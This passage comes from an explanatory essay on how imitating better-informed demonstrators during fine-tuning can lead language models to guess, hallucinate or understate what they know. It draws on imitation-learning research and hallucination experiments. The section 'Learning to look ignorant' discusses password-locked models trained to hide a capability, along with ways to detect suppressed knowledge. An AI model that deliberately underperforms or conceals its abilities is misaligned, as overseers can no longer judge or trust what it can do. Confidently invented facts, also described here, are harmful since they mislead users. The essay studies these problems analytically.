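A guess can also affect what the model writes next. Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that imitates the expert without that knowledge chooses each box half the time. But the expert's chosen box contained the prize in every demonstration, so once the model has chosen a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, even though the true probability is still one half. The researchers called this a self-delusion, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world.

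Similarly, in the film example, suppose the imitator has written "The film is Rogue One", and the user asks who directed it. In training, when the assistant's earlier reply contained a title, the demonstrator who wrote it knew the title. A model that has learned this pattern will treat "Rogue One" as settled and name that film's director, even though it has no better evidence for the title than before. This is one way a model might continue an earlier mistake, as in Schulman's description of pattern completion.

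Ortega and colleagues proposed treating the model's own outputs as interventions, meaning actions taken by the model itself, which are therefore not evidence about facts it lacked. The probability of "Rogue One" would then stay at 0.4 after the model wrote it. Ordinary SFT doesn't treat outputs this way, because the demonstrator wrote all of the assistant's lines in the training data.

### When the demonstrator's extra knowledge does no harm

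A knowledge mismatch only matters if it affects what the demonstrator writes. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on imitation learning outside language models, gives a sufficient condition for a student to copy its teacher perfectly: given what the student observes, the teacher's action does not depend on the teacher's extra information. In the notation above, this means $\pi(y \mid x, z)$ is the same for every $z$.

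Translating a supplied paragraph comes close to meeting this condition, because the content of the answer is in the prompt. A trainer who knew everything about Han Solo could still write the same translation. Creative requests often come close too, although a story about a real person may depend on facts. The film question fails the condition because the correct reply is different for each possible title. This supports Goldberg's decision to limit the argument to knowledge-seeking queries, but other tasks can also require knowledge, such as when a translator has to know which of two people with the same name a text refers to.

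### Memorizing the answer and nothing else

One reader of Goldberg's essay asked how true answers could teach a model to lie, when the model might simply learn the answer it was given. Goldberg had accepted this possibility, writing that if the model memorizes the question and answer, the training does no harm but has little value, because developers want the model to answer questions that aren't in the training data. If the model does generalize from examples it can't answer, it learns to make things up.

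The objection also shows a limit of the derivation. In Poisoned Doors, the rewards move each time while the doors look the same, so a student that can't see the rewards can't do better than the average. The Han Solo question, however, has the same answer every time, so a large model can bring its loss on that question close to zero by memorizing "Solo". The averaging formula therefore better describes what the model should do with a new question, where it has no memorized answer to use.

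Goldberg's claim that his argument "provably holds" is too strong. The proof covers an ideal imitator that lacks $z$, but not how a real network generalizes from a particular set of examples, which determines whether a few unknown facts cause a widespread habit of guessing.

The film example does give a reason to expect some of the habit to spread. Raising $f$ from 0.5 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.68, and one change in behavior could do this for every film question. Memorizing "Solo" lowers the loss by 1.61, but only on that question. A model would therefore probably learn to answer before it learned most of the answers. Learning to answer isn't harmful in itself, since it also makes the model useful on questions it can answer.

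### Adding the missing knowledge through training

Several readers of Goldberg's essay objected to Schulman's view that SFT leaves a model's knowledge graph fixed and changes only how the model uses its facts. Developers often update all of a model's weights during SFT, which could add "Solo" to the graph. One reader argued that full fine-tuning is then essentially more pre-training, and nobody says pre-training teaches models to lie. Another asked why training even just the last few layers should leave the model's knowledge unchanged.

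These are good objections to the picture, and a network has no clear boundary between stored facts and the function that uses them. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that boundary, though. Training on "Solo" can teach the model the answer to that question and perhaps some related ones, but users will ask about many other films. Even if every prompt in InstructGPT's small SFT set had added a fact, the set would have covered very little of what people might ask.

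The argument is strongest for isolated facts and weaker where a model can work out the answer. According to one reader, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described fine-tuning a model to do arithmetic correctly, including sums with very long numbers. The numbers in a sum determine its answer, so a model that learns a method for addition can work out sums it has never seen. In that case, training on examples the model couldn't do would make it more accurate on new ones. A model can't work out the title of an unfamiliar film with a similar method.

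### Unknown facts in pre-training

Pre-training has the same mismatch on a much larger scale. The people who wrote the text knew things the model didn't, and every fact was new to the model at some point. If copying better-informed writers causes guessing, base models should guess too.

Gao accepted this. The post describes prompting GPT-3 to act like an agent as a form of behavior cloning, in which the model copies all the demonstration-like text in its training data. It cites hallucinations in GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the problem. On this view, SFT can't be the original source of hallucination, but it could still make the problem worse or fail to correct it.

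The pre-training dataset is much larger than the SFT dataset and repeats many facts in different forms, which gives the model more chances to learn them. Its writers also vary more. In the Talk RL interview, Schulman described a base model as something like an ensemble of everyone who wrote on the internet, and fine-tuning as a way to narrow the range of styles it produces. Some of those writers express doubt or admit that they don't know. If 4% of the replies a base model imitates were "no idea", it would give that reply a probability of 0.04. SFT on conversations where the demonstrator always answers would reduce this probability toward zero.

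That reduction could be small in practice, since people online usually don't reply to questions they can't answer. A base model may therefore already have a strong tendency to guess. Measuring how much SFT adds to that tendency requires experiments, because the formula can't determine it.

### Whether developers must use RL

Goldberg concluded that developers "must use RL" for knowledge-seeking queries, because they can't tell which demonstrations go beyond the model's knowledge. With RL, a model that often makes things up should get low scores and learn to stop. This depends on the scores being accurate, and Gao warned that a model can learn to exploit flaws in whatever measure the developer uses.

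Contractors writing demonstrations in 2022 probably couldn't tell what the model didn't know, but the developer has the model and can test it. Gekhman and colleagues' sampling method finds many questions that a model can't answer, though it makes some errors and takes considerable compute. A developer could use those results to remove or rewrite demonstrations before SFT.

Removing demonstrations whose answers the model doesn't know might not be enough to prevent guessing. If every remaining demonstration gives an answer, the model never gets an example of what to do when it doesn't know. Unknown examples may encourage guessing, but it doesn't follow that a model trained only on known examples would abstain.

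Research on other kinds of agents also suggests that RL may not be the only solution. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that developers often address the imitation gap by adding an RL phase for the student. Its own method instead hides the private information from the teacher, so the teacher learns behavior that the student can copy. Human trainers can't forget what they know, but a developer could ask them to write only what the model's knowledge can support.

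Part of the disagreement is about what counts as RL. Goldberg used the term for any method with an external scoring function. Under that definition, sampling a model's answers, checking them and fine-tuning on the good ones could count as RL, even though many researchers would call it supervised training. His conclusion is easier to defend in this broad sense, but it is then little help to a developer choosing an algorithm.

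Goldberg also recognized that RL may need some supervised training first. If a model never writes "I don't know", RL can't reward it for doing so, so he suggested starting with demonstrations that include some abstentions. Poisoned Doors is an extreme case of the same problem. A student that has learned to copy the teacher rarely tries the coded door, and Weihs and colleagues point out that if the code is long, the student has practically no chance of finding it during later RL. The student would have done better there to start RL without first copying the teacher.

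## When the demonstrator knows less, asks different questions or uses different tools

A demonstrator who has never heard of Science of Mind may write "I don't know" when a user asks who founded it, even if the model reliably names Ernest Holmes. SFT on that reply makes the model less likely to give the correct answer. Even when the demonstrator and the model know the same facts, they may differ in how often they need to ask a question, search or use a calculator.

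### Learning to look ignorant

Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* warned that a model that knows more than its demonstrator will copy the demonstrator's worse decisions, so developers may underestimate it. Suppose trainers answer 30% of questions about religious movements correctly, get 20% wrong and write "I don't know" for the rest. A model that knows every answer still gets its lowest loss by matching those proportions. If it can tell which questions trainers find hard, it will withhold the answers to those questions in particular. It will then appear not to know things it does know, even if it has no intention to deceive.

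*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gave a reason to expect some of this in chatbots. People tend to write about what they know, so a model trained on the web often answers questions about water as a hydrologist would. Training on demonstrations gives more weight to what paid non-expert raters write, so the model may then use less specialist information. Cunningham offered this as a possibility, and noted that fine-tuning improves most benchmark scores.

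He also described a hypothetical model that predicts the positions of the planets better than people do. If a user asks it where Venus will be on a certain date, it gives the answer a person would give. If the prompt is the start of a sentence reporting where observers saw Venus on that date, the model gives its own, better prediction.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models built to hide an ability in this way. The researchers fine-tuned each model to give a weaker model's answers to ordinary prompts, and a stronger model's answers when a password appeared at both ends of the prompt. Most of the training examples with weaker answers contained a wrong password, so that only the right one would produce the stronger answers.

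A model trained on ordinary demonstrations has no known password that unlocks its full knowledge, so it takes several tests to tell whether the model lacks a fact or has learned not to state it. A developer can first sample the base model on the same questions. If the base model answers correctly and the fine-tuned model doesn't, SFT may have suppressed the answer or erased it. A prompt that asks for an encyclopedia entry may bring the answer back, and a probe may find it in the activations. The developer can also fine-tune the model briefly on correct answers to unrelated questions. Those answers don't contain the missing facts, so if accuracy on the original questions jumps, the model probably had the facts all along. Failing every test is weaker evidence that the model lacks the facts, because another prompt might still have worked.

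### Asking and calculating as often as someone else

Gao also imagined an environment where using a calculator slightly reduces the reward. A model that copies a person will use it when the person would have needed it, even if the model is much better or worse at mental arithmetic than the person.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the calculator is always right, and using it deducts 0.1 points. The calculator is then worth using whenever the chance of being right without it is below 0.9. The chances below are invented. The clone is a model that has learned the demonstrator's choices exactly but does its own mental arithmetic.

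| Calculation | Demonstrator's chance unaided | Model's chance unaided | Demonstrator's and clone's choice | Best choice for the model | Clone's average score | Best average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Unaided | Unaided | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 23 × 17 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Unaided | Calculator | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 to the 12th power | 0.50 | 0.99 | Calculator | Unaided | 0.90 | 0.99 |
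| 4,816 × 739 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Calculator | Calculator | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the four calculations are equally common, the clone averages 0.848 and the best policy averages 0.945. Both use the calculator half the time, so a developer who checked only how often the model used it would see nothing wrong. Most of the loss comes from 23 × 17, which the clone answers without the calculator, as the demonstrator did, even though it lacks the demonstrator's skill at arithmetic.

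The same applies to clarifying questions. A trainer who knows which Benedict a question refers to has no reason to write "Which Benedict do you mean?" as the assistant, so the model, which does need to ask, has no example of doing so.

### Searching as often as someone else

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Do not Guess*, measured this problem in search agents, models that alternate between reasoning and searching. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on successful traces from a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The questions came from HotpotQA, where answers usually depend on more than one article. The student searched 1.89 times per question, compared with 3.02 for the teacher. It scored 47.9 on word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 60.3 for the teacher.

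A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have searched 3.02 times, so copying the teacher's rate can't be the whole explanation. The small model searched only 1.72 times before this training, and it sometimes got the format of a search call wrong. But the teacher's frequent use of its own memory in the traces did matter. When the researchers kept only traces in which the teacher consistently searched for information, the student searched 2.47 times and scored 57.6.

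They also had each model answer its most confident 10% of search queries from memory instead of searching. The teacher's score fell by 0.6 points, and the fine-tuned student's fell by 15.0. The researchers concluded that small models should always search, although the score they used doesn't penalize searching.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge*, isolated the effect of the teacher's knowledge by using the same 3-billion-parameter model as teacher and student. In the training they studied, the student writes the trace and the teacher scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to produce it. They compared the teacher's scores for 698 searches with and without a relevant fact in the teacher's context. Adding the fact lowered the scores for 251 (63.4%) of the 396 searches that had helped the student reach the correct answer, so a student trained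 on those scores would learn to avoid many searches it needed.

Their remedy estimates whether the student can already recall the fact. If it probably can't, the training gives more weight to a version of the teacher told to look for evidence. Compared with an earlier method, their 7-billion-parameter model made about 7% fewer searches on single-fact questions and 3% more on questions that needed several facts. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 47.2% to 48.0%.

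Developers can also choose a teacher that knows less. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) reports that leading models often narrow a question to a few candidate answers from memory and then search only to check them. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b as the teacher partly because it knew less about subjects such as the arts, which they thought made its traces better suited to a student that also knew little.

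### A teacher who never needs to look around

Robotics researchers often train a teacher that can see a full map, then have a student copy it using only a camera. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls such a teacher "inimitable" because the student can learn only the average of its actions, as derived in the previous section. Weihs and colleagues called the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

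One of their examples is a corridor with a goal at one end. The student starts in the middle and can see only a short distance. Suppose there are ten squares on each side and the student can see one square ahead. It should pick a direction and walk nine squares, until it can see that end. If the goal is there, it needs one more step, and if not, it needs 19 more to reach the other end. The whole trip takes 19 steps on average.

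The teacher knows where the goal is, so it always goes straight there. A student that can't see the goal and copies the teacher's average behavior moves left half the time and right half the time. It takes an average of 81 steps to get nine squares from the start and ten more to reach the goal, for a total of 91. The teacher never had to check one end and turn back, so it never demonstrated the behavior the student needed.

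The researchers tested this by training students with behavior cloning on a two-dimensional version of the task. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher could see exactly as far as they could, but much worse when it could see even slightly farther. The largest differences in sight didn't always give the worst results. In Poisoned Doors, the best imitators averaged a reward of −0.59, close to the predicted loss of two thirds of a point. A method that imitated the teacher only where the student could predict its actions, and used RL elsewhere, reached a reward of 1. The researchers had designed both tasks to expose the gap, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to chatbots.

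### When a model treats its own action as evidence

The corridor student chooses each step without regard to the last one. If it could also see its previous steps and had trained only on the teacher's walks, it would never turn around, because in those walks a first step to the right always meant that the goal was on the right.

This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues illustrated with a prize and a frog. They also gave an example in which the expert makes mistakes. There are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model learns these probabilities from records of the expert's play, but it doesn't know which machine is best in a new game, so it starts by giving each one a probability of 20%.

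Suppose the model happens to play machine 3 and loses. Let $\theta$ be the best machine, $a$ the machine played and $o$ the outcome. If the model treats its own play like the expert's, it updates its probabilities by

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ is the evidence from the choice of machine, which is valid only if the player knew $\theta$, as the expert did. Treating the play as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$, removes that factor:

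$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel out.

| How the model treats its own play | Weight for machine 3 | Weight for each other machine | Probability that machine 3 is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| As evidence | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33 |
| As an intervention | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 / 3.25 = 0.08 |

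The first method raises machine 3's probability from 0.20 to 0.33 even though the machine has just lost. Under this method, playing machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by 6 and losing divides them by 3, so each further play that loses doubles those odds. Under the second method, each loss divides them by 3.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. With the first method, the model settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of those, it played machine 3 nineteen times and never tried the best machine. With the second method, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

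In a chat, the model's words are actions and the user's words are observations. Chat formats mark who wrote each message, but that alone doesn't solve the problem, because in the training data the demonstrator wrote the assistant's messages.

Ortega and colleagues propose letting the learner act and then asking the expert what they would have done at that point. Recorded demonstrations can't provide this, because a recording no longer shows what happens next once the learner does something different. Another recording might begin with the learner's action, but the hidden fact might be different there. They considered it an open problem how a learner could avoid the delusion using recordings alone. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) gives a more optimistic assessment of training in two stages. The model can learn the structure of a task from recordings, which takes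 a lot of data, and then lose the delusion through a smaller amount of training on its own interactions.

### When the learner can discover the hidden fact

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studied a similar problem with five options and unreliable feedback. In some settings, a behavior-cloning learner was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 steps and was right one time in five, the same as chance. A learner that treated its own actions as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback contained any information.

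Behavior cloning worked in other settings, and a small change in the reliability of the expert or the feedback could determine whether it succeeded. If the slot machines' feedback were right 99% of the time, a loss would divide a machine's odds by 99, which would outweigh the factor of 6 from having played it. The model would then switch to another machine. A less reliable expert would also help, because the model's own choice would be weaker evidence that the machine was good. Consistent with this, behavior cloning worked with a wider range of feedback in the experiments when the expert made more mistakes.

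The researchers proved that a learner trained on its own interactions can eventually match the expert's average performance under certain conditions, mainly that the feedback reveals enough about the hidden fact and that early mistakes don't cause lasting damage. More history doesn't help every learner. In one experiment, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, and the learner could observe only whether the robot was above or below that speed. A behavior-cloning learner performed worse when it was given its last five steps.

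In conversation, a user's correction or a search result can reveal the hidden fact. If a user asks where Benedict is and leaves after one answer, the model gets no such feedback. Even a correction may not be enough if the model gives too much weight to its earlier replies. Ortega and colleagues opened their paper with an imagined fast-food assistant that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the customer has said the menu is tacos.

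The delusion disappears when no hidden variable affects the demonstrator's choices. If the slot-machine expert played at random, $P(a \mid \theta)$ would be 0.2 for every machine and cancel out, so both methods would give machine 3 a probability of 0.08 after the loss. The delusion also disappears if the prompt states which machine is best, because then the model's choice can't change what it knows about $\theta$. *RAIL* enforces this condition in training by restricting the teacher to information the student can recover from its own observations.

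### Language-model agents with better-informed teachers

A teacher's extra information can be useful if it leads to advice the student can follow. Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better than Your Teacher*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to do household tasks in a text game. The teacher, GPT-4o, corrected the student's attempts and could see where every object was. The student doesn't learn how to find a mug in the next game if the teacher sends it straight to the right cabinet, but it does learn to search if the teacher suggests checking the places where people usually keep mugs.

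The researchers compared teachers that used different amounts of this hidden information. Success was 73.1% with minimal use, 91% with an intermediate amount and 5.22% with excessive use. They had told the teacher not to reveal what it could see, but such an instruction may not work. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a model secret hints and telling it never to mention them was unsuccessful.

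The hidden information can also be the solution to a problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 math problems, with and without a correct solution in the prompt. With the solution, its average score rose from 0.30 to 0.98, and its responses shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per response. Per thousand tokens, they fell by about two thirds, from 14.0 to 4.7.

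They then fine-tuned the original model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other and tested it without solutions. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.79%. Training on responses written without the solution lowered the score slightly, to 51.04%, while training on responses written with it lowered the score to 20.21%. The students had copied reasoning that depended on a solution they no longer had. The same model wrote both sets of responses, so the larger drop wasn't caused by a teacher with more facts in its parameters. The responses written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so part of the drop may have come from learning to stop too soon.

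## Experiments on how fine-tuned models answer questions beyond their knowledge

If SFT teaches a model to guess, changing the demonstrations that go beyond its knowledge should change how it responds to new questions it can't answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on data sets that differed only in how they treated unfamiliar questions.

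### Scoring how unfamiliar a question is

Before fine-tuning, the researchers gave the base model each question after a few solved examples and scored its errors. For TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, the score was the number of wrong answers in 12 samples, and a training question counted as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For the multiple-choice test MMLU, the score was $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the base model gave to the correct letter. A question counted as unfamiliar if this score was above 0.36, which means $p$ was below about 0.70.

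These are loose standards for calling a question unfamiliar. A trivia question counts as unfamiliar even if the model gets it right five times in 12, and a multiple-choice question does even if the model gives the right letter a probability of 0.65. SliCK would probably label that trivia question as at least WeaklyKnown. The unfamiliar training questions therefore included many that the model half knew, which may have made the two groups less distinct. For the test questions, the researchers showed how responses changed as the score rose instead of relying on a cut-off.

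### The blind guess

Kang and colleagues reasoned that a familiar demonstration is easy to learn because the base model already connects the question with its answer. An unfamiliar question has no such connection to build on. The model can still lower its loss by giving one well-chosen distribution of responses to every unfamiliar question, which they called a "blind guess":

$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i,\, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

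Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $x_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its training signal, and $L$ is the loss. In SFT, $s_i$ is the demonstrator's response and the loss is $-\ln P(s_i)$. If response $y$ occurs $n_y$ times among $n$ unfamiliar examples, the sum is $-\sum_y n_y \ln P(y)$, which is smallest when $P(y) = n_y / n$. The blind guess is therefore the mix of responses demonstrators gave to unfamiliar questions.

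The blind guess is calculated in a similar way to the best imitator's answer, which averages over everything the demonstrator might know. But the imitator's average depends on the question, so the imitator who didn't know the name of the Han Solo film still offered film titles. The blind guess ignores the question, so taken literally, it could answer a question about a film with the name of a river.

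The hypothesis is that the model learns $P_{\text{unf}}$ for the unfamiliar training questions and then falls back on it for new unfamiliar questions. Researchers had seen similar behavior in networks with no pre-training, whose predictions drift toward a constant as inputs become less like the training data. That constant reflects the whole training set, whereas Kang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned language model's fallback to reflect only the unfamiliar part of its fine-tuning data.

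### Multiple-choice questions with skewed answers

For MMLU, the researchers made two training sets, each with half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first, the answers to both kinds of question were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

The second set can help distinguish between several things a model might learn. Across the whole set, A and D are each the answer one time in eight, and B and C are each the answer three times in eight. A model that learned only these frequencies would use them as its probabilities when guessing, but a model that can tell which questions are unfamiliar can do better.

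| Guess on every unfamiliar question | A | B | C | D | Average loss on unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All letters equally | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Overall letter frequencies | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.981 |
| Blind guess | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |

On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models gave the correct letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split across all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. The second model did this even on questions whose correct answer was A or D, where both B and C were wrong. Guessing evenly among all four letters would have got a quarter of those questions right.

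### "I don't know" in the right places and at random

The TriviaQA experiment is closer to what a chatbot does, because the model writes its own answer and can decline to give one. The researchers made three training sets. The first had the true answer to every question. The second had true answers to the familiar questions and "I don't know" for the unfamiliar ones. The third had "I don't know" as often as the second, but on randomly chosen questions.

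To illustrate what the blind guess predicts with invented numbers, suppose that 600 of 1,000 training questions are familiar and the other 400 are unfamiliar.

| Training set | "I don't know" on familiar questions | "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | Predicted rate on new familiar questions | Predicted rate on new unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers only | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
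| "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions | 0 | 400 | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know" at random | 240 | 160 | 40% | 40% |

The models trained on the first two sets answered most familiar questions correctly. As questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the one trained to abstain on unfamiliar questions wrote "I don't know" more often.

This comparison alone doesn't reveal the cause. Only one of the two training sets contains "I don't know", and it uses the phrase only on unfamiliar questions. A model might abstain more just because it has seen the phrase often. But the random set contains the phrase just as often, and the model trained on it didn't abstain more as questions became less familiar. The effect therefore depends on which questions the demonstrators decline to answer, not only on how often they decline.

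The result also implies that the base model had some signal of which questions were beyond its knowledge, because otherwise the second model couldn't have abstained on the right new questions.

In the version published in 2025, Kang and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA experiment with Mistral 7B and found the same pattern. They also found that models fall back on a blind guess when trained with RL or as reward models. They presented these results in charts without giving percentages in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

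The TriviaQA experiment is a limited test of Schulman's argument because the researchers sorted responses only into correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know". The results support the claim that a model copies the kind of response it saw on unfamiliar questions, but they don't test whether its wrong answers ignore the question. Only the multiple-choice experiment tests the formula literally.

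The more important limit is that none of the three TriviaQA training sets left out the unfamiliar questions, so the experiment can't show whether training on true answers to those questions made the model guess more. A model trained only on familiar questions would also never have seen "I don't know", and it might guess just as often. The results are good evidence that demonstrations on unfamiliar questions can control how the model responds to new ones, but weaker evidence that well-informed demonstrations caused the guessing.

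### Longer answers about obscure subjects

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 on the opening sentences of Wikipedia entries, using 104,539 biographies for one task and 10,000 descriptions of films and books for the other. An automated checker split the models' answers into claims and checked whether each was true. On average, only 47% of the claims in the models' biographies and 45% of those in their plot descriptions were true.

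As subjects became less familiar, the answers stayed about as detailed but contained more errors. *Sam and Friends* was a puppet show, but when asked for its premise, the model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. A Wikipedia entry normally begins with details its writer has checked, and the model wrote in that style whether or not it had learned the details. These models all trained on the original Wikipedia sentences, though, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have written after SFT on less detailed ones.

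### Imitating ChatGPT

Like Schulman, Goldberg expected a model trained on a stronger model's answers to hallucinate more. Goldberg added that the weaker model might also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer but the stronger model couldn't.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) ran a range of tests on models trained on ChatGPT's output. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of this output. The largest source was a website where users shared their ChatGPT conversations, which provided about 50,000 conversations after filtering.

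About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The students had also learned ChatGPT's style. The table compares LLaMA before and after training with a second answer from ChatGPT to the same prompts, which gives a rough upper limit.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA | LLaMA after 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
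|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Their factual accuracy did not improve in the same way. The researchers tested it with Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects in Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
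|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's short answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

After training on the broad mix, the models sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT but answered fewer questions correctly than before. In one example, the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. The fine-tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without expertise or much time could easily miss errors like these.

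We would expect this from Schulman's argument, but other explanations fit too. Natural Questions gives credit only for an exact match, so a student that had learned to write full, conversational replies could lose points on facts it still knew. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drop to a conflict between conversational training data and the format of the tests. They didn't report how often the students abstained, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 17 to 10 was due to false answers. The students' tone would have become more authoritative even if they had known every fact in the demonstrations.

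The results for models trained on short factual answers complicate the argument further. ChatGPT wrote the 6,000 questions and answers in that set, and since it scored much higher than LLaMA, many of the answers were probably beyond the student's knowledge. Yet training on them raised the scores by 5 and 7 points, probably because the students learned to give short answers in the expected form. This doesn't contradict Schulman, because the test counts only correct answers, so a student that guesses on every question loses nothing and will sometimes be right. But training on a better-informed demonstrator's answers can make a model more accurate on new questions, even if it also encourages guessing.

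The researchers also found that the students became less toxic, because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. ChatGPT declined these requests for safety, not because it lacked the knowledge to answer, so Goldberg's warning about copying a teacher's ignorance remained untested.

Gudibande and colleagues agreed with Schulman that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to extract what it already knows, and suggested that developers may want to avoid introducing new knowledge at that stage. Their experiments support the claim about extraction better than the suggestion about new knowledge. Moving to a larger base model raised accuracy, while adding more of the broad conversation data did not. But they didn't test the suggestion, which would require comparing training on questions the student model could already answer with training on questions it couldn't.

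### InstructGPT's lower hallucination rate

The best-known evidence against the argument comes from OpenAI. A reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that in the InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, the SFT model hallucinated less than both the base model and the models trained further with RL. The reader was puzzled that people now blamed SFT for hallucinations and credited RL with reducing them.

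A third-party copy of OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, includes figures for all three models.

| Model | Rate of hallucination on customers' prompts | Score on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 41.4% | 0.224 |
| SFT model | 7.8% | 0.206 |
| InstructGPT | 17.2% | 0.413 |

The paper's rate for InstructGPT is 21%, not 17.2%. Ouyang and colleagues combined models of different sizes in that comparison, which may explain the difference. With either figure, SFT removed most of the hallucinations raters found in GPT-3's output, and RL brought some back.

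Another reader replied that combining results across model sizes was misleading, because the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters. The reader added that InstructGPT did better on other measures, such as attempting the right task. The reader also counted failures to follow instructions as types of hallucination, but that definition is too broad, since a model can follow an instruction perfectly and still invent a fact. Even if the SFT model's advantage over InstructGPT was limited to one size, its advantage over the base model would still need explaining.

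The better explanation is that the raters were checking tasks with supplied text, where there is little or no knowledge mismatch. A good demonstration of such a task shows the model how to use only information from the text, and Goldberg expected supervised training to work well on these tasks. GPT-3 also tended to stray from the task, which can easily add information that wasn't in the supplied text.

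These figures rule out the broader claim that SFT on human demonstrations makes models hallucinate more in general. They also count against the idea that adding RL reliably reduces hallucination, since RL seems to have increased it here on tasks where a rater can check the answer against the prompt. The contractors whose rankings guided the RL prioritized helpfulness over truthfulness, and may have preferred fuller answers that included some made-up details.

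TruthfulQA's questions are closer to the kind in dispute, because the model gets no text to work from. SFT left the score slightly lower than GPT-3's, and RL almost doubled it, which is the order Schulman and Goldberg would have predicted. But the test is built around common misconceptions, so a model can fail by repeating a falsehood it has often read rather than because it lacks the fact. The scores also seem to count only answers that were both truthful and informative, since the paper reports that InstructGPT gave such answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Admitting ignorance isn't informative, so it wouldn't raise a model's score. The drop from 0.224 to 0.206 is therefore poor evidence that SFT increased guessing.

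### Evidence from later studies

Lin, Luyu Gao and colleagues found that the usual sequence of SFT and RL fails to make models more factually accurate and often leads them to state more falsehoods. They traced part of the problem to training on knowledge that is new or unfamiliar to the model, which human-written demonstrations can contain. The InstructGPT result was more favorable to SFT, but it concerned whether summaries kept to a supplied text, while this study examined whether a model's statements about the world were true.

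Guessing can also begin without any demonstrations of how to answer. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that as soon as models began to get facts right about the individuals they were trained on, they also began to give confident wrong answers about individuals they had never seen, though with less confidence than for familiar ones. This supports Leo Gao's view that hallucination doesn't originate in SFT. It also fits the TriviaQA results, because a model could use the difference in confidence to decide when to abstain, once its demonstrations give it a reason to.

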